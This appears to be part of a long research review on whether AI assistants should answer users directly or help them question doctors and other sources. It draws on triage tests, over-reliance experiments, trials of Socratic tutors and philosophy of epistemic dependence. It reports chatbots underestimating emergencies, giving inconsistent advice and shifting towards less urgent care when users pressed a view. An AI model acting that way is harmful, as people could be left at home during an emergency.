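Tests without real users give mixed results for newer models, partly because the results depend so much on the test's format. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies.

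That figure rests on only four of the 60 cases, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out. The original test also made the model choose a letter from A to D and didn't let it ask questions. They gave the basic version of each case to six frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in several formats:

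| Format | Within the acceptable range, all 60 cases | Urgency underestimated, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those replies told the patient to get care the same day, though the right answer was to go to an emergency department immediately. Many of the free answers also told the patient to go sooner if some further sign was present. A single-message test can't credit this advice, because the patient never gets to reply.

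With the payoffs above, questions alone would be slightly better than a direct answer if p is 81.8%, and the direct answer would be slightly better if p is 84.4%, so the format of the reply is enough to reverse the choice. We shouldn't read much into this, because a reply that is one level too cautious does less harm than one that leaves someone with ketoacidosis at home. But anyone setting a threshold needs to measure p in the form in which people will use the assistant.

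These cases also give the model a tidy, complete history, so they leave out the stage where Bean and colleagues found that much of the information went missing.

### The answer depends on how the user asks

Two participants in the Oxford study sent nearly identical messages about the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to mention anything else.

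In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording more systematically. They wrote pairs of opposite questions about summaries of clinical trials, such as whether a treatment is safe and whether it is dangerous. Eight models answered both questions in each pair using the same summaries. Another model then judged whether the two answers agreed about what the trials had found.

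A model's answers to opposite questions agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it answered the same positive question twice. Wording therefore had a real but modest effect, and most of the inconsistency occurred even when the question stayed the same. The gap was 3 percentage points for single questions and nearly 8 in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view. Plain language did no worse than technical language.

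The larger gap in conversations matters because people use chatbots by conversing with them. Someone who starts out hoping that a treatment works may push the model slightly closer to agreement with each message. Hua and colleagues cite a related result from the ChatGPT Health test. When friends or family played down the symptoms, the tool's advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 3.7 to 36.6).

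An assistant could help by suggesting neutral wording for the user's question. "How well does this treatment work, and what harm can it do?" is a better question for a doctor or another AI system than "This works, right?" This use is only plausible, because Yun and colleagues compared positive and negative questions and didn't test neutral ones.

### When the model is the better source

The most serious objection to question support is that the model may give better answers than the person it sends the user to. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with help from a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without it, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In the worked example, if the model is as reliable as the source, a direct answer is better at any level of access because the user gets the same accuracy without the visit. Withholding an answer can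 also be paternalistic when there is good reason to trust it.

This objection is strong for general questions. If the woman with the low reading wants to know what creatinine is, or why a muscular build affects the estimate, sending her to a doctor would waste her time and the doctor's. The objection is much weaker for questions about her own kidneys, because even a better model would still have only one blood reading to work from.

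Whether an assistant answers or helps the user ask someone else should depend on the question as well as the model. A good assistant could explain what eGFR means, say plainly that one reading can't establish kidney disease, and suggest asking when to repeat the test.

### When there is nobody to ask

Question support is worth nothing to someone who can't reach a source. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) estimates that 43 million Americans ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. Some of them presumably have no doctor or can't afford to see one. In the worked example, a model should answer such a person whenever p is above 2/3.

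For some questions, a pharmacist or a published guideline may be good enough and much easier to reach than a doctor. An assistant with information about local options could help a larger share of users reach a source, which would help more than refining their questions.

If a model needs less confidence to answer people without a doctor, they will also receive more of its mistakes. The same 2025 work raises the concern that people with less education and weaker health literacy may get worse advice from chatbots. Plain wording made no difference with the trial summaries in Yun and colleagues' study, which is mildly reassuring, but the models were given the right documents. Someone who asks a vague question at home may not get the same evidence. Even so, on these payoffs, an answer that is right 80% of the time is better than none, and refusing to give it would not make a doctor easier to reach.

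### When there is no time to ask

In an emergency, having no answer is no longer harmless. Suppose that it costs 2, the same as a wrong answer. With 60% access, question support is then worth

0.60 × 0.80 − 0.40 × 2 = −0.32,

and a direct answer wins whenever p is above 0.56. A list of questions for next week's appointment would be a terrible reply to someone with ketoacidosis.

In an emergency, the most useful answer is often where to go for help. For example, a model can tell a user with a swollen calf that a doctor should look at it today, which is both an answer and a referral. The model can be confident in that advice while still unsure whether the calf contains a clot.

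A model can also help the user explain the problem to the person they ask next. Hua and colleagues also told the models to write a short summary that the patient could read to a clinician. The models did so in 10 of 12 cases, and in none without the instruction. The vomiting patient's summary included the diabetes, the skipped insulin and the strange breathing. Nobody rated how useful the summaries were, but a frightened patient could easily forget one of those facts.

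Sending everyone to an emergency department isn't a good solution either. In one run without the instruction, a model warned a 60-year-old man with stomach pain about a possible heart attack before it knew where the pain was or how bad it was. Too many false alarms would fill hospitals and teach people to ignore the warnings. To avoid both mistakes, a model has to ask a few questions before deciding whether the user has time to ask someone else.

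## Do assistants that ask questions make people rely less on wrong advice?

Designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce how much wrong advice they accept. But in the best-known experiment, people were no more accurate overall, apparently because they also rejected more good advice. Most trials of Socratic chatbots measure how much students learn rather than how much they rely on wrong advice, and their results are mixed.

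Question support is mainly meant to make people more likely to ask a better source, but hardly any of the experiments measured whether they did. This outcome is separate from how accurate people are while they have the assistant and how well they do after it is gone.

### How to measure over-reliance

Researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong, then measure over-reliance by how often people accept wrong advice and under-reliance by how often they reject correct advice. A study needs both measures because an assistant's design can reduce over-reliance just by making people reject all advice.

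Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions right, and people who reject its wrong answers find the right one half the time. People who reject its right answers always make a mistake, because they pick a different answer.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 90% | 90% | 73 |
| Design that makes people wary of all advice | 50% | 50% | 45 |
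| Design that makes people reject everything | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Design that helps people spot errors | 90% | 50% | 77 |

If researchers measured only over-reliance, they would rank the design that leaves people with 10 right answers as the best. They would also see no difference between wary people and people who can spot errors, though the wary people get 45 answers right and the others get 77.

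People may also agree with a wrong answer because they would have made the same mistake alone, so researchers need to know what people would have said without the advice. They can include a comparison group that gets no advice, or have each person answer before seeing the advice and count how many switch. Counting switches is more precise, but answering first may make people rely less on the AI.

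*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticizes earlier research on AI explanations for looking only at over-reliance and not comparing the results with people's unaided decisions. Its randomized experiment found no evidence that either of two explanation styles, or both together, improved any form of reliance.

How much people say they trust an AI is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not change how much AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning.

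### Questions in place of explanations

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on an AI that asks instead of telling. The researchers had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no feedback, some got an AI's explanation of what was right or wrong with the reasoning, and some got the same kind of information as a question. For example, such a system might ask whether one case is enough to support a general rule, instead of explaining that it isn't.

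People who got questions were significantly better at recognizing flawed statements than people in either of the other groups. This supports using questions to get people to reason, but it doesn't show whether questions reduce over-reliance, because the AI never gave wrong advice.

A mistaken assistant can also ask misleading questions. If a chatbot asked the woman with the low eGFR what her result suggests about the stage of her kidney disease, it would be assuming that she has the disease. She might find this assumption harder to notice than a statement that she has kidney disease, because the conclusion would feel like her own.

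Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice that cites this experiment, recommends the technique as a possible way to reduce over-reliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with their actual users.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but its advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals because it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

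Two versions of the AI showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Three others used cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt snap judgements. In one, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the last, they had to click a button to see it.

These are the results for finding the ingredient to remove:

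| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion accepted | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter. When the AI was wrong, people using them found the right ingredient more than three times as often, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI.

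Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have lost elsewhere most of what they gained. With the AI wrong on a quarter of the meals, accuracy on the other three quarters was roughly

(0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 ≈ 0.72

when people saw the suggestion immediately, and

(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

with the forcing designs. People gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, and chance could explain the 5-point loss. Taken at face value, they mean that forcing people to think pays off only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. That could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

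Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so a 30-second wait may work as well as committing to an answer first. People often cite this experiment as evidence for committing first.

Users rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). Across all the designs, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses its interface based on what users like could therefore choose the one that misleads them most.

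Buçinca and colleagues also worried that only people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, would benefit. The full task was to choose both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, while people low in it went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% for people low in it. The benefit may be larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, but this experiment doesn't show that only they benefit.

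Later studies have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking). *Engaging with AI*, which compares ways to support people's decisions, warns that reflective questions could make people overthink or rely too little on AI.

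It is also unclear how far any of this applies to chatbots. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most studies of over-reliance use multiple-choice decisions with one correct answer. People using a chatbot often have no clear point at which they accept or reject advice, and a wrong idea from an early message may become part of how they think about the problem.

### What people can do after the assistant is gone

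An assistant that gives answers could also make people worse at noticing its errors later, if they never learn to solve the problem themselves. The best-known experiment on this is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part over four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

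Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints but not the answer, and some without AI. All of them then took a test without help. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports the results compared with pupils who had no AI:

| | Practice problems solved | Test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
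| Tutor version | 127% more | No difference |

The tutor version therefore prevented the harm but taught pupils no more than practising without AI. Measuring only the practice session would have suggested that the tutor more than doubled what pupils could do. Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that pupils who had AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned. They may therefore not have noticed the problem.

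In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect in adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, without AI, that half scored 4.15 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower than the other half. They were not significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some spent several minutes writing a single request.

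The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs to find mistakes in an AI's code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them to debug.

What programmers asked the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. The four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%. The four who repeatedly asked it to find or check their bugs took the longest and averaged 24%. Asking about concepts may protect learning, but these groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the better ones may simply have asked better questions.

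Answers from AI don't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests, and the gain was still there a week later. The July 2026 version of the paper lists other trials with the same pattern. In one, medical students who spent a week reviewing orthopaedics with ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an unassisted exam than those who used ordinary internet resources.

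The difference may be due to what the AI replaced. The Turkish pupils could use it to skip the practice that was supposed to teach them. Contractor and Reyes found that their students spent less time writing and more time looking for information, which accounted for part of the gain.

### Do study modes work?

AI companies now offer Socratic assistance through features such as ChatGPT's study mode and Gemini's Guided Learning. In October 2025, *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to evaluate these features systematically in live classrooms. OpenAI and Google have since reported trials of their own products.

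OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Two groups used different versions of study mode, and a control group used online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, though technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

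Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a much larger trial, with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes were meant to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons, with pupils working in pairs and a teacher leading the lesson. The other classes had their usual lessons. Guided Learning raised scores on a test written by an outside company by 0.26 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

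Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. The benefit rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation in starting score. If the relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06 and a pupil one above gained about 0.45. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation and reading skills partly explain this, which seems likely, since pupils who struggle to read a question will get little from it. But *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which slower, more Socratic help benefited students with less prior knowledge the most.

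Neither company compared its study mode with the same chatbot giving answers. The trials therefore support using these products over search engines or ordinary lessons, but they can't show that withholding answers caused the benefit. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) has the same problem. It tested an AI tutor in British classrooms, with human tutors checking its messages. Students got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time after the AI tutor's help, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The AI tutor used a Socratic style, but it also differed from the human tutors in many other ways.

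*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers classes whose instructors built their own assistants. Nineteen classes used Socratic coaches, 18 used study tutors, and 25 used assistants that explained course material and answered questions about deadlines. An average over all these classes mixes different kinds of assistants, so it provides little evidence about Socratic questions.

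*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports that practising mathematical proofs with AI support made no difference to students' exam scores. Students who used the chatbot more did worse, though this may be because struggling students sought more help.

### Socratic chatbots against more direct ones

The most informative trials change only how the chatbot helps. Eastwood and colleagues randomly assigned 132 students in a beginners' Python course to one of four assistants built on GPT-4o. Two Socratic assistants guided students only through questions. The other two gave short, direct explanations, but not complete solutions. One assistant of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code, and the other had access only to the chat.

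Afterwards, students had to find and explain a bug they had already fixed. About 64% of those with a direct assistant gave a full explanation, compared with about 49% of those with a Socratic one. The gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that Socratic help leads to better understanding.

The Socratic assistants also took more work. Students sent 11.1 messages per problem to the one that couldn't see their code, and 4.7 to the direct assistant that couldn't see it either. The Socratic assistant that could see the code was rated lowest for help with completing the tasks, at 3.5 out of 5, while the other three scored above 4. Perhaps students found it especially annoying that it could see their mistakes but wouldn't tell them what they were.

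Of the 132 students, 20 said they had used another chatbot during the study, including 7 of the 30 assigned the least popular assistant. The differences between groups were not significant. Most of the 20 complained that their assigned assistant gave inadequate guidance, and one said it used "circle reasoning", answering questions with more questions. The true rate may well be higher, because the researchers excluded students who never used their assigned assistant.

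Other research suggests that switching is hard to prevent. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the paid participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so in a second pilot after a stricter warning. People who are free to choose will presumably be less patient. If users leave a Socratic assistant for an ordinary chatbot, the assistant can't protect them from the chatbot's mistakes.

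However, the setting makes a big difference. In the Sierra Leone classes, 69% of pupils used Guided Learning for at least the 12 hours requested, and only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get answers. Those pupils had a teacher in the room, a classmate sharing the device and a lesson built around the tool, none of which a student doing homework alone has.

Even students who stay with a Socratic tutor may find it stressful. In *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), high school students showed more signs of stress and did more of the thinking when AI tutored them than when it worked with them or solved the problem for them. Some of that stress may be a normal part of learning, so reducing it wouldn't necessarily help them.

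In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) report a trial of two chatbots that would not supply answers or write any part of pupils' essays. The 65 secondary-school pupils revised an argumentative essay with either a general tutor or MAIKE, a Socratic chatbot that analysed each essay and asked about its weak points. MAIKE's users devoted more of their messages to ideas than the general tutor's users did (56% against 44%), and fewer to matters such as grammar or where to put a sentence. After a correction for testing several outcomes, chance could explain this difference. MAIKE was also slow, typically taking 18 seconds to reply, compared with 4 for the general tutor.

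About 40% of the pupils improved their essay scores, and those who carried ideas from the conversation into their revisions tended to improve more. But good pupils may be more likely both to use ideas from the conversation and to improve. Favero and colleagues also cite a study in which a Socratic agent led to larger gains in critical thinking and argumentation than either a generic chatbot or no AI.

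Comparisons with more direct chatbots give no consistent result. Hints were clearly better than full answers for the Turkish pupils, but questions were no better than short explanations for the Python students. A plausible reading is that an assistant should avoid doing the whole task for the student, and that whether it helps with questions or explanations matters much less.

None of these learning trials measured whether students became less likely to accept wrong advice from AI. A student who understands fractions can more easily notice a chatbot's mistake about fractions, but may still trust the chatbot too much to check for one.

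### Do people check with anyone else?

Whether an assistant protects the woman with the blood result from a wrong answer depends mainly on whether she asks her doctor. The experiments provide very little evidence about how assistants affect that decision.

Danry's experiment comes closest to answering this question. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people who got questions from the AI had a stronger desire to verify information with additional sources. That is encouraging, but actually checking is much harder than wanting to, particularly when it requires booking an appointment.

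Indirect evidence suggests that people check more carefully when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes a study in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions, whereas sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Giving users a question to ask their doctor also makes checking easier, so it might help in the same way. But users can read a source on the screen in seconds, whereas they may still have to wait ten days for the doctor's answer.

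In the earlier worked example, whether to give an answer along with the questions depended on how many people would still check the answer. An experiment could measure this directly. People would ask an assistant about problems on which it is sometimes wrong, and could consult a reliable reference with a little effort, such as a minute of their time. Researchers would randomly assign them to get an answer, an answer with suggested questions to look up in the reference, only those questions, or Socratic questions about their own reasoning.

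The researchers would then compare how often people checked right and wrong answers. If suggested questions raised the share of people who checked a wrong answer from 30% to 45%, a study with about 160 people per group, each shown one wrong answer, could detect the difference. If people also checked right answers more often, the questions would have made them more careful in general but no better at telling when to be careful. The extra checking might be fine if it takes a minute, but much less so if it takes up a doctor's appointment.

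Researchers would also need to record which other sources people consulted. The Python students who left their assigned assistant turned to another chatbot. A second chatbot can help when the first only asks questions, and a disagreement between them may at least alert someone to a problem, but they can both be wrong even when they agree.

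## Does help with questioning protect a person's epistemic autonomy?

Help with questioning can protect people's epistemic autonomy even though they still rely on experts. Someone who takes a good list of questions to a doctor will still mostly believe the answers, but the list helps them judge how far to trust the doctor and get the facts they need for their part of the decision. Nobody seems to know whether this help also makes people better at asking questions later.

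Suppose a scan shows that a 79-year-old man has an aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of his abdomen that could burst. He will see a surgeon next week about an operation. An AI assistant writes him eight sensible questions about the risks, the anaesthetic, the pain and the hospital stay. None is about what will probably happen if he doesn't have the operation. He doesn't notice, and the surgeon doesn't bring it up.

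The assistant has told the patient nothing false and hasn't told him what to do, but he may still agree to major surgery without considering the alternative. He also just depends on a surgeon now instead of an assistant. If autonomy meant working everything out for himself, he would have none in either case.

### Why relying on an expert can be rational

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that people can rationally believe something without evidence of their own if they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. For example, a man with an aneurysm can't read his scan and may not follow the surgeon's explanation. But if he has good reason to think that the surgeon has made the necessary inquiries, he can rationally believe that the aneurysm is dangerous.

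According to Hardwig, someone who tried to be autonomous about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A patient shouldn't make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on the problem. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on experts but rejects Hardwig's claim that an expert's word gives them no evidence. Both views allow the man with the aneurysm to believe the surgeon, so the dispute hardly matters in his case.

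If Hardwig is right, a list of questions gives patients only a limited check on their doctors. He thinks the right questions expose only the more obvious quacks, because spotting the others takes a doctor's knowledge. A patient who asks other doctors about a surgeon comes to depend on them too. The patient can object that waiting might be safer, but only someone with the surgeon's expertise can judge whether the objection is sound.

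Hardwig allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. A list based on his view would therefore have fewer technical questions and more about the surgeon's interests, such as whether the hospital also looks after patients who decide against surgery.

Hardwig also limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence. An estimate of how likely the aneurysm is to burst is such a claim. Whether avoiding that risk is worth a long recovery depends partly on what the man wants from the rest of his life, and the surgeon is no expert on that. The missing question matters so much because its answer gives the man the medical information he needs for a decision that only he can complete.

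Elizabeth Fricker, in *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006), also rejects the ideal of complete self-reliance for humans, but she expects more of the listener, who should take a speaker's word only if he recognizes that the speaker is sincere and better placed to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists her among the reductionists, who think a listener needs positive reasons to believe a speaker is reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony.

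That is awkward for an assistant, because "ask your surgeon" is more testimony. The assistant could help by explaining why the surgeon is better placed to answer, for instance that she has the patient's scan and can examine him. He can partly check this at the appointment, and if she hasn't looked at the scan, he has one less reason to trust her.

### How a patient can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful than Hardwig. He agrees that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons, but thinks the novice can still have reasons to believe that one expert's case is better than another's. He lists five kinds of evidence for this. He doesn't write questions for patients, but each kind suggests one:

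| Evidence about the expert | Question the man could ask |
|---|---|
| Arguments for and against the expert's view | What would a doctor who advised against surgery say, and how would you reply? |
| Agreement from other experts | Would most specialists recommend surgery for an aneurysm like mine? |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | What training do you have in this operation? |
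| Interests and biases | Do you or the hospital gain anything if I choose surgery? |
| Track record | How many of these operations have you done, and how did the patients do? |

The experts' arguments are the hardest evidence for a novice to use, because much of what an expert says is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. But a novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth answers, since a practised speaker can give them without knowing more.

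In an ordinary appointment the man sees only one expert, so he can't watch a debate. The first question in the table partly makes up for this by getting the surgeon to present the other side. The question missing from his list would do much the same. A surgeon who can explain what usually happens to people with untreated aneurysms of this size has probably thought about both options. If she dismisses the question, he has a reason to get a second opinion.

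Goldman warns that agreement between experts can be worth little. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's own word. Similarly, a second surgeon's agreement adds little if she simply trusts the first surgeon's letter, or if both surgeons repeat the same AI model's answer. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself remains a suitable ideal for experts. Such independence helps patients who can't judge a scan, because a second opinion is most useful when the second surgeon has looked at the scan herself.

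On Goldman's account, then, a question list can make a dependent person more autonomous. The man still relies on the surgeon, but for reasons he could give to someone else. A weakness of the method is that most of the answers come from the surgeon he is trying to judge, who may not admit to poor results.

### Should the expert's view replace the patient's own reasons?

Linda Zagzebski goes further than Hardwig in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Suppose the man conscientiously judges that he is more likely to reach the truth by believing the surgeon than by working it out himself. Zagzebski argues that the surgeon's belief should then replace his other reasons on the matter rather than add to them, which philosophers call preemption. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a further condition, that the man would have had reason to believe the opposite if the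 surgeon had believed it. Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) summarizes the argument and replies to objections.

Zagzebski thinks deferring to the surgeon is compatible with the man's autonomy and even follows from it, because he governs himself by reflecting carefully on whom to believe, and that reflection leads him to defer. On her view, questions that help him decide whether the surgeon deserves his deference would support his autonomy. Once he has decided that the surgeon does, his own doubts about the medical facts should no longer count.

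In her view, people do not automatically take priority over machines. She accepts that a satellite navigation system can be an authority, although she agrees that trust between people adds something important. If the man had good reason to think an assistant was more reliable than the surgeon on some question, her account would favour believing the assistant.

The main argument for preemption is about track records. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, traces it to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions about aneurysms, the surgeon is right 90% of the time and the man 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. The surgeon alone is right on 36% of questions (0.9 × 0.4) and the man alone on 6% (0.1 × 0.6). If he always defers, he will be right 90% of the time. If he sticks to his own view in a random quarter of their disagreements, he will be right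 only

0.90 − 0.25 × (0.36 − 0.06) = 0.825

of the time.

Lackey objects that preemption leaves people with no grounds for rejecting outrageous claims. She imagines a churchgoer whose pastor, a trusted authority on morality, says that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer has plenty of evidence against this, but under preemption it no longer counts. Lackey therefore prefers to treat experts as advisors. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a version of the authority view meant to avoid her criticisms.

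In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) discusses another defence, from the philosopher Thomas Grundmann, that laypeople can still reject an expert's claim if it contains a logical mistake, if other authorities disagree, or if it conflicts with another discipline. Jäger replies that such evidence isn't always available, and that a layperson may have a good reason that the authority has never considered. The man might remember a dangerous reaction to an anaesthetic 40 years ago that isn't in his records.

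A little arithmetic suggests that the track-record argument proves less than Raz thought. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the surgeon's word makes her answer 9 times as likely as the alternative. The man's hunch, which is right 60% of the time, is worth only 1.5 to 1. When they disagree, the odds still favour the surgeon by

9 / 1.5 = 6

to 1. If he weighs his hunch correctly, he will side with her every time and be right 90% of the time, just as if he had thrown the hunch away. But he can still change his mind if he then learns something that counts against her answer by more than 6 to 1, for example that she was looking at another patient's scan.

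The catch is that people often weigh evidence badly. Lackey describes experiments, which Zagzebski uses in support of preemption, where the task is to predict a light that flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. Humans tend to choose green on only 75% of their guesses, which makes them right

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

of the time. So complete deference may be the better policy for someone who can't resist overruling an expert, even though careful weighing would be better still.

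Complete deference has its own dangers. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey argues that competent experts who are predators pose a new problem for preemption. Jäger (2024) explains in *False Authorities* that such experts use their status as cover for predatory behaviour. A patient who has learned to set his own reasons aside may find it harder to recognize this behaviour.

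The man has reason to ask the missing question on either view of the surgeon. If she is an advisor, he needs her answer so that he can weigh it. If she is an authority, her answer settles the medical facts, but he still has to decide how much they matter to him. A list of questions would help him more on the advisor view, because he could also use it to challenge her on the facts.

Jäger's own account comes closest to describing an assistant that helps people ask questions. He argues that what he calls Socratic authorities can improve people's understanding even if they don't know the answer, by introducing new reasons and showing how the old ones fit together. An assistant that has never seen the scan could do this by explaining why the risk of surgery means little unless it is compared with the risk of not having it, which would improve understanding much more than a bare list of eight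 questions.

### What does it take to ask well?

Watson (2018), in *Educating for Good Questioning*, defines a good questioner as someone who "acts competently in order to elicit worthwhile information". Besides writing a good question, the questioner has to judge whom to ask, when, where and how. In one of Watson's examples, someone at a crime scene puts a reasonable question to the wrong person by asking the detective's three-year-old daughter whether she has checked for fingerprints.

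A ready-made list replaces part of the skill of questioning, because it gives the man most of what he needs to ask. He still has to raise the question early enough for the answer to matter, before he agrees to a surgery date. He also has to follow up. If the surgeon says the aneurysm could burst, the man needs to ask how likely that is and over how many years.

A list might also build the skill, but probably only if he understands why each question is there. "What happens if I do nothing?" is as useful for a root canal or a lawsuit as for an aneurysm. He could use the question for the rest of his life if he sees that it applies generally, but may soon forget it if he only reads it off a sheet.

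An assistant could help him learn by having him write his own questions first, then pointing out what he missed and why it matters. That takes more effort, and he may not want a lesson when he is frightened and has an appointment on Tuesday. Watson argues that schools should teach good questioning because it helps form intellectual character. This is plausible, but her argument concerns years of practice at school, so it doesn't show that people learn anything from a single list of questions.

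### Autonomy as support to take part

*Navigating High Risk Surgery* (Taylor, Rathouz and colleagues, 2017), the protocol for the trial of the American surgical question list, bases the list partly on a different idea of autonomy, called relational autonomy. This is a family of views on which people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships and social circumstances. On these views, whether the man thought of the question alone matters less than whether he can take a real part in the decision.

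The group's earlier analysis of more than 90 conversations before high-risk operations makes this approach attractive. Surgeons tended to describe the disease as something broken and surgery as the way to fix it, without explaining how the operation might affect the patient's independence or other illnesses. When surgeons encouraged questions, patients regularly asked about practical details, such as the time of the operation or whether they would get stitches or staples.

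A patient who thinks to ask about surgical staples has no meaningful control over the decision just because the question is his own. He has more control if a printed sheet prompts him to ask what would happen without surgery, even though someone else wrote the question. This is a good answer to the worry that asking a borrowed question can't be autonomous.

But under relational autonomy, support counts only if it helps people take part. The mailed list had no significant effect on patients' questions, so there is little evidence that it met the standard its designers chose.

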